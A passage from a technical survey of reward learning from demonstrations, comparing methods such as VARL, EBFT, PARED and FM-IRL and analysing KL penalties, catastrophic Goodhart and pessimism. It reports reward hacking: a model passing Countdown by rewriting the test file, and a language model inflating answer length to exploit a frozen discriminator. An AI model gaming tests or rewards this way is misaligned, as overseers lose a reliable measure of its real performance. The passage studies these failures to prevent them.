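Damani and colleagues tested VARL on a version of Countdown in which the model could pass by rewriting the test file. Although 10 per cent of the demonstrations cheated this way, the model trained with VARL cheated only 1 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning followed by training on the verifier produced a cheating rate of over 96 per cent. During VARL training, cheating rose around step 30, then fell almost to zero. They suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator began to classify it as the model's behaviour. The true success rate rose from 20 to 60 per cent.

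**EBFT** (energy-based fine-tuning), the method of Jelassi and colleagues, trains no discriminator. A frozen copy of the starting model turns each answer y into a list of features φ(y), and the reward for a generated answer ŷ is

r(ŷ) = 2φ(ŷ)·φ(y*) − 2φ(ŷ)·E[φ(ỹ)]

where y* is the expert's answer and the average is over the model's other answers ỹ to the same prompt. The first term rewards similarity to the expert and the second penalises similarity to what the model already writes. This is the kernel reward from GMMIL with a simple kernel. Although the feature network stays frozen, the second term changes with the model.

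Suppose experts give answer A 70 per cent of the time and answer B the rest, while the model always gives A. If each answer has its own feature, the average reward is 2(0.7 − 1) = −0.6 for A and 2(0.3 − 0) = 0.6 for B, so training moves the model towards the expert's mix. A likelihood reward would still favour A.

On programming questions, EBFT solved 54.8 per cent of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 48.3 per cent for fine-tuning and 53.5 per cent for training with a verifier. It also predicted held-out expert answers better than fine-tuning did, while training with a verifier made the model worse at this than it was at the start. Jelassi and colleagues tested models of up to 7 billion parameters and trained on continuations of only 8 tokens. The improvement in feature matching did extend to longer answers.

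The table includes PARED, the method that Wiliński and colleagues propose.

| Method | What it compares | Does the reward change during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-RLignment | Samples from a fine-tuned model and from the original model | No |
| RARO | Pairs of expert and model answers | Yes, the critic trains with the model |
| VARL | Extracted content or summaries of expert and model answers | Yes, a discriminator is retrained |
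| EBFT | Average features from a frozen network | The features stay fixed, but the model's average changes |
| PARED | Eight measured features of each answer | Yes, a discriminator is refitted |

### PARED: a reward from eight features

PARED (Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations) reduces every answer to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the proportions of five topics, and the length in tokens divided by 2,048. Another language model gives the two scores. A statistical model finds the topics from word patterns, so they have no predefined meaning.

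A logistic discriminator then estimates the probability that the answer came from the expert:

D = sigmoid(w·P(z) + b)

Here z is the list of eight features, and P(z) contains the features, their squares and all their pairwise products, 44 terms in total. The weights w show which properties increase the reward. The reward is log D, and training penalises the model's KL divergence from its starting point. The method regularly refits the discriminator, giving half the total weight to the initial data and half to recent answers and the matching demonstrations.

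Wiliński and colleagues used 4,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written for two audiences, adults and children. They trained a separate discriminator for each audience and a single model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to answer both. A different language model compared pairs of answers to 400 new prompts per audience. It judged each pair in both orders, and a change of verdict counted as a tie. The table shows win rates against the original model, excluding ties. Direct scoring uses the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores as the reward. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs in which the expert's answer counts as better than the model's.

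| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fine-tuning | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| PARED without fine-tuning | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then direct scoring | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

PARED gained 6.8 percentage points over fine-tuning alone. Excluding ties doesn't explain the gain, because when ties count as non-wins, the win rates are 74.9 per cent for PARED and 65.3 per cent for fine-tuning alone. Pursuing high helpfulness and harmlessness scores doesn't explain it either, because using those scores directly made the fine-tuned model worse.

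The gain is harder to explain as closer imitation, because further training with PARED after fine-tuning increased a measure of the overall distance between the model's features and the expert's from 0.0075 to 0.0236. The judge still preferred the answers, so part of the gain may reflect its stylistic preferences.

On a second model, Gemma 3 4B, adding PARED raised the win rate from 50.1 to 61.8 per cent, but direct scoring reached 75.9 per cent. The confidence intervals account for the limited number of test prompts, but not for differences between training runs. All the demonstrations came from language models, so the study doesn't show how well PARED learns from human demonstrations.

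#### The length-exploitation study

Wiliński and colleagues repeated the training after fine-tuning with a frozen discriminator. The discriminator's weights on length were positive (+2.57 for adults and +3.75 for children), as were its weights on squared length (+2.75 and +0.88). The model could therefore increase its reward by writing longer answers.

| After fine-tuning | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---:|---:|
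| Average length, first 50 steps | 574 tokens | 553 tokens |
| Average length, last 50 steps | 1,480 tokens | 648 tokens |
| Chance that an expert answer outscores a model answer | 7.6% | 54% |
| Win rate against the original model | 58.1% | 85.8% |

The frozen reward drove the model to write answers almost three times as long as the expert's, which averaged 532 tokens. For adults, lengthening an answer from 574 to 1,480 tokens adds about 2.4 to the discriminator's log-odds through the two length terms alone, which multiplies the odds of "expert" by more than ten. With positive weights, these two terms rise without limit as answers get longer, whereas an accurate density would fall at lengths the expert never used.

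The model clearly exploited the reward, despite the KL penalty. Its answers usually outscored the expert's, but its win rate fell well below the 79.0 per cent it had after fine-tuning. With refitting, long answers became examples of the model's own behaviour, so length earned less reward. In a direct comparison, the judge preferred the model trained with refitting 84.2 per cent of the time.

The frozen reward produced no such growth in length when the model hadn't been fine-tuned first, and a direct comparison of the two schedules was inconclusive. Retraining the reward doesn't always control length either. When Damani and colleagues gave VARL's discriminator complete stories instead of summaries, it relied heavily on length, and the model's answers swung between longer and shorter.

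Removing length from PARED's features worked almost as well as refitting. With the other seven features, the fine-tuned model reached 83.7 per cent using a frozen discriminator and 84.6 per cent using a refitted one. Removing a feature takes less computation than refitting, but someone has to identify which feature to remove, as with the scoreboard in Pong. This is easier in PARED because its discriminator has only 44 weights to inspect.

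## Ways to keep the policy where the reward is reliable

Refitting PARED's reward on the model's own long answers removed much of the incentive to write them, and NEAR adds noise to the demonstrations so that its energies cover more of the space. Both methods change the reward. Other methods try to keep the policy away from places where the reward is wrong.

### FM-IRL's penalty on the student's actions

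FM-IRL uses its flow-matching model a second time, as a generator. With the label "expert", the model produces state-action pairs (s_G, a_G) that resemble the demonstrations. The policy, called the student, maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] − β E‖a_π − a_G‖²

where a_π is the student's action and β is the weight of the penalty. Wan and colleagues describe the computing cost as minimal, although at their settings the flow model takes 100 steps to generate each pair.

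They tested penalty weights of 0, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2 on Fetch-pick, the block-lifting task. The student learned better with 0.5, 1 or 2 than with no penalty, and 2 worked best, so they used it in their main experiments. A follow-up, *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), added weights of 5 and 10, with two random seeds each. Both slowed learning. After 7 million steps, the student had roughly caught up with a weight of 5 but was still behind with 10.

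These tests measure success at moving a block, not the reward's error outside the expert data. The penalty could have helped even if the reward had no errors. AIRL and WAIL never succeeded on this task, which suggests that an arm rarely finds a good grasp by trial and error. A penalty that pulls the student towards the expert's grasping actions would shorten that search. To tell whether the penalty helped by avoiding reward errors or by shortening the search, someone would have to compare the learned reward with actual success in the states that students visit at β = 0 and at β = 2. Choosing β by success rate also requires a measure of success, which a person with only demonstrations may not have.

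A test in the 2026 paper comes closer to the penalty's purpose by varying the block's starting and target positions more than the demonstrations did. The student's success rate on Fetch-pick barely fell, while those of DRAIL and VAIL dropped sharply once the variation exceeded 1.25 times the original. But the comparison doesn't include a student trained without the penalty, so we can't tell how much of this robustness comes from the penalty and how much from the reward.

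#### The average of two good actions

Squared error has a known weakness when experts do the same task in different ways. Suppose that in some state the experts choose action −1 or +1 equally often. For a student that chooses action a, the expected penalty before weighting is

½(a + 1)² + ½(a − 1)² = a² + 1

The penalty is 1 at action 0 and 2 at either expert action (−1 or +1), so it is lowest at an action no expert takes. If −1 means passing an obstacle on the left and +1 means passing it on the right, action 0 goes straight into the obstacle.

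The reward can still correct the student, but with β = 2, an expert action has to bring over 2 more return than action 0 before the student prefers it. Whether it does depends on the reward's scale. In the 2026 version, the discriminator divides both flow-matching distances by a temperature of 0.1, which multiplies the reward by ten, so a difference of more than 0.2 before scaling would be enough. Dividing by 0.1 also pushes the discriminator toward saturation, although Wan and colleagues say the temperature prevents it. For the earlier movement, with an expert distance of 1.2 and an agent distance of 3.0, it raises D from 0.86 to almost exactly 1.

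They also respond to the concern about averaging, using a maze where 40 per cent of experts go left first and 60 per cent go right. They argue that the flow model rewards both routes, so the student can find one and commit to it. This argument addresses the reward but not the squared error, which is still lowest at the experts' average, 0.2 if left is −1 and right is +1. A penalty on the distance to the nearest of several generated actions would mostly avoid this problem, because it would usually be zero at both expert actions.

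#### Which states the penalty covers

The formula in *FM-IRL* doesn't specify the state in which the student chooses a_π. The paper's appendix explains that the flow model generates states as well as actions so that the penalty covers the expert's states, which suggests that the student acts in the generated state s_G. If so, the penalty is behavioural cloning on generated data. It may keep the arm from drifting, but it doesn't directly pull the arm back once it has drifted a centimetre to the left.

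Read another way, the formula compares the student's action in a state it has visited with an action generated for an unrelated state. This would pull every action towards the expert's average over the whole task, mixing the commands for approaching the hole with those for pushing the peg in, which seems unlikely to help.

The 2026 version removes the ambiguity by taking states the student has visited and using the flow model to generate an expert-like action in each. Wan and colleagues compare this to DAgger, with the flow model in place of the human expert. The penalty now applies in states where the student has drifted, but the flow model has no demonstrations there either. The same network also supplies the reward, so it could give a bad target action a high reward.

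The two papers report identical results for the six-task comparison and for the test with worse experts, even though the penalties they describe differ. Those results therefore can't show which version works better.

### KL penalties and heavy-tailed errors

A more common penalty keeps the policy close to a reference policy π₀, such as the clone of the operator or a language model before reinforcement learning. If U is the learned reward for a complete run, the objective is

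E[U] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the two-action example, suppose π₀ chooses −1 and +1 with equal probability. A policy that always chooses +1 has a KL divergence of log 2, or 0.69, while a policy that chooses 0 has an infinite divergence. This penalty is small when the student commits to a single route, so it doesn't have the averaging problem.

The usual version of the penalty compares action probabilities in the states the policy visits, so it can stay small even when the policy visits very different states from the clone. Suppose the clone drops the peg with probability 0.001 at some step. A policy that always drops it there incurs a penalty of log 1,000, or about 6.9, and no further penalty if it then imitates the clone's actions exactly. If the frozen reward is too high by 0.1 per step after the drop, the policy gains 19 over the remaining 190 steps, which exceeds the penalty at β = 1. *Catastrophic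 Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) cites work by Laidlaw and colleagues that proposes penalising changes in the occupancy measure for this reason. That penalty would count every step after the drop, but it requires an estimate of how often each policy visits each state.

#### How a small divergence can hide a large error

Kwa and colleagues study a problem that affects both versions. They write the learned reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error has a heavy tail if the probability that it exceeds x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. They prove that if the error has a heavy tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high learned reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference.

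The proof raises the probability of a reward above some threshold t to c/t and leaves the rest of the behaviour almost unchanged. The average reward rises by about c or more, because outcomes worth at least t now occur c/t of the time. The divergence is approximately

(c/t) · log((c/t) / P₀(U > t))

where P₀ is the probability under the reference policy. The table shows the divergence for c = 10 with two kinds of tail. In the first, P₀(U > t) = 1/t³, which is heavy. In the second it is e^(−t), which is light.

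| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can raise its average reward by at least 10 with almost no divergence from the reference policy, by doing something that earns an extremely high reward once in 100,000 runs. It behaves like the reference policy in the other 99,999 runs, so if V has a light tail, the average of V also stays about the same. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

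The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow during training, so V could still improve. The version for sequential decisions also assumes that transitions are deterministic and that the return depends only on the final state. Text generation fits this, because the final state is the whole answer. A robot arm's return sums rewards along the way, so it fits the second assumption only if the state records the run so far.

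#### When the penalty is enough

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. If V and X both have light tails and are independent, and V has no upper limit, then the true value of the best policy grows without limit as β falls towards zero. For complete answers, the best policy under a KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀ · exp(V/β) · exp(X/β)

Because the error X is independent of the true value V, the last factor doesn't change the distribution of V. The policy improves V as much as it would with a perfect reward, but some of its divergence goes toward raising X. If V and X are both Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, then at β = 0.5 the mean of each rises by 2, so half of the apparent improvement is real.

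Independence is the doubtful assumption. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the error averages zero at every true value V. V follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward is exact except when V lies between −1 and 1, where the error is Gaussian with variance 4. Selecting only for very high learned reward then picks mediocre answers with huge errors, because those are far more common than answers that are really that good. The paper says the average V of the selected answers approaches 0 as the reward threshold rises. It should approach 1, because answers with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach the threshold, but in either case harder selection stops producing better answers.

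This resembles the earlier example of familiar and strange approaches, where errors were larger for the worse behaviour. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence is why optimising small reward models too far lowered true quality in a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models that score language models' answers. One scored 30,000 random token sequences. The other, Starling 7B-alpha, scored random sequences and 16,000 sequences written by a language model. The rewards looked roughly normal, apart from an ambiguous result for Starling on random tokens. A search for token sequences with high Starling rewards found none that a policy could exploit without a large increase in KL divergence. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would increase KL divergence by 13.35 and the average reward by only about 0.02. A stronger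 search might find worse cases, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

Several rewards from generative models can't have a heavy upper tail because they are bounded above. VIPER's log-probabilities and the negative denoising loss never exceed zero before any exploration bonus is added. A log-density or an unclipped log-ratio has no such bound. Clipping adds one, though Kwa and colleagues warn that it can distort a reward whose true values are heavy-tailed, such as a trading agent's profits.

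A KL penalty can be insufficient even when the reward has an upper bound. PARED's reward is log D, which never exceeds zero, but the model still exploited the frozen version of this reward by writing long answers. An error that grows with length can explain that failure, but heavy tails can't.

### Pessimism where the reward is uncertain

A penalty for leaving a reference policy is the same whether the reward is accurate in the new place or not. Pessimism instead lowers the reward according to how uncertain it is. A common way to estimate the uncertainty is an ensemble, a set of models trained from different random starting weights. If m(x) is their average score for a behaviour and d(x) is the standard deviation between them, the pessimistic reward is

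r(x) = m(x) − κ d(x)

where κ sets the degree of caution. The table returns to the thousand familiar approaches worth 10, with errors of standard deviation 0.1, and the thousand strange ones worth 8, with errors of standard deviation 1. It gives the expected score of the best candidate of each kind.

| Reward | Best familiar approach | Best strange approach |
|---|---:|---:|
| One model | 10.3 | 11.2 |
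| Average of five, independent errors | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Average of five, errors correlated at 0.8 | 10.3 | 11.0 |
| The same correlated average, with κ = 1 | 10.3 | 10.6 |

Averaging alone is enough to make the arm choose a familiar approach if the models' errors are independent. If the errors are correlated, the strange approach still scores higher after the penalty until κ reaches about 3. The models share most of their errors, so their disagreement reveals only a small part of the total error. Five flows trained on the same photographs had this problem when they all assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to photographs. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed to score each step, and it penalises a good recovery if the models disagree about it.

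#### Uncertainty about what happens next

In offline inverse reinforcement learning, the agent can't practise and has to rely on a world model fitted to recordings. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (2023) applies pessimism to this setting. It fits the reward by maximum likelihood, using a model of the expert's policy that is penalized where the world model is uncertain. The penalty addresses errors in predicting the consequences of actions, which could otherwise distort the reward too.

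Sparse data often makes both the dynamics and the reward uncertain, but the reward can be unreliable even where the dynamics are well predicted. For example, a robot arm moving through empty space is easy to predict. A world model could therefore correctly have low uncertainty about an arm folded behind its own base, while the reward for that position is still arbitrary. A penalty on uncertain dynamics would then do little to keep the policy away from that position.

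#### Treating the reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a reward written by a person as evidence about what that designer wants, interpreted in light of the environments the designer had in mind. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the central assumption that designers tend to choose a written reward if it leads to behaviour with high true reward in the training environment. Inverse reward design uses the written reward to infer a probability distribution over true rewards, so the agent can plan cautiously in a new environment.

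Knowing that the reward is uncertain keeps an agent out of unfamiliar situations only if the agent also plans to avoid risk. Suppose a designer writes a reward for peg insertion in a workshop with no cables on the table, and the arm then moves to a workshop where a cable is in its way. The designer's reward is consistent with any true value for touching the cable, because there were no cables in training. Suppose that value is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10, and that crossing the cable saves 1. The average gain from crossing is 1, so an arm that maximises the average crosses. An arm that plans for the worst case, a loss of 9, goes round.

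Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that their approximate methods can help reduce harmful side effects and reward hacking. Applying the idea to a reward from a generative model requires a different assumption, because nobody chose that reward by watching the behaviour it produces. The evidence is the fifty demonstrations, and the distribution should cover all the rewards that fit them. Many rewards do, so the distribution can be very wide, and its shape outside the expert data depends mostly on the method's prior assumptions.

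*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also learns a range of rewards from recorded demonstrations and trains policies that take risk into account. Its range describes how the reward varies from one occasion to the next, for example because a robot occasionally fails, rather than uncertainty about what the reward is. Even if an arm received the same reward every time it folded behind its base, the demonstrations would still not show what that reward should be.

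### Smaller updates

Some methods limit how far the policy or the reward moves in one round of training. GAIL already limits the policy's steps. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) also controls the reward's steps. Its practical algorithm, PIRO, repeats four operations:

1. It trains the policy for several rounds on the current reward.
2. It runs the policy and draws a batch of expert data.
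3. It changes the reward to increase an objective estimated from both sets of data, and repeats the sampling and the change several times.
4. It adjusts a coefficient, using a preset target, before the next round.

The old reward stays as the reference point while the new one changes. Changing the reward in small steps addresses the instability that retraining causes, but it also slows correction. If the arm has just found an exploit, a reward that can change only a little per round will keep scoring that exploit highly for a while.

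A limit on each update keeps the new policy close to the previous one, but it can't by itself stop the policy from moving slowly to a false peak. Suppose each update shifts the mean of a Gaussian policy by 0.14 standard deviations, which is a KL divergence of about 0.01 from the previous policy. After 100 updates in the same direction, the policy is 14 standard deviations from where it started, and its divergence from the starting policy is about 100. A penalty that uses the starting policy as a fixed reference would count that whole distance.

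### New demonstrations where the agent strays

All these methods use only the data already in the recordings. An operator who takes over when the arm has drifted adds new data from states where the reward is unreliable. DAgger collects this kind of data for behavioral cloning. Wan and colleagues replaced the expert with a flow model because their setting has only a fixed set of demonstrations. This saves the expert's time, but the student can't learn anything from the model that isn't in those demonstrations.

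Adding the new labels to a reward model's training data can reward the policy for returning to states where it failed. Suppose the recordings contain 5,000 state-action pairs, and the arm keeps getting stuck at one position beside the hole. The operator labels 500 of those visits with the correct command. A conditional model learns what to do at that position, as intended. A joint density of states and actions also learns that experts are often there, because the position now makes up 9 per cent of the data. If the arm's reward is that log-density, the arm may gain by going back and getting stuck again.

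Recording complete recoveries reduces the problem, because most of the new data then lie on the way back to the hole. The method could also give the first moments of each recovery less weight, or use them only to model actions given states. On a real arm, someone must also let the arm reach the bad positions safely before the operator can demonstrate a way out, and each new policy may stray to different positions. Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can help decide which visited states need demonstrations first, but it won't reveal errors that the members share.

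### The cost of staying close

Keeping the policy near the data limits exploitation, but it also limits how far the policy can improve on the expert. A KL penalty depends only on how unusual a behaviour is under the reference policy. Suppose the arm could take a shortcut that adds 50 units of true reward, or exploit an error that adds 50 units of false reward, and the reference policy would do each with probability one in a million. No value of β allows the shortcut and blocks the exploit, because both have the same gain and the same KL divergence of 13.8. The penalty is 13.8 with β = 1, which is too small to prevent either, and 55 with β = 4, which is enough to prevent both.

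Pessimism has the same difficulty if the ensemble disagrees equally about both. More demonstrations could separate them if the operator can show the shortcut, and a direct measure of success could too.

Even FM-IRL's developers haven't settled how much improvement to expect from this kind of method. In their 2026 paper, Wan and colleagues say in one place that an imitator can hardly surpass its demonstrations, and in another that some of their policies did, perhaps because the flow model had captured the general strategy behind the expert's behaviour. Their test with experts of different quality gives little support to the second claim.
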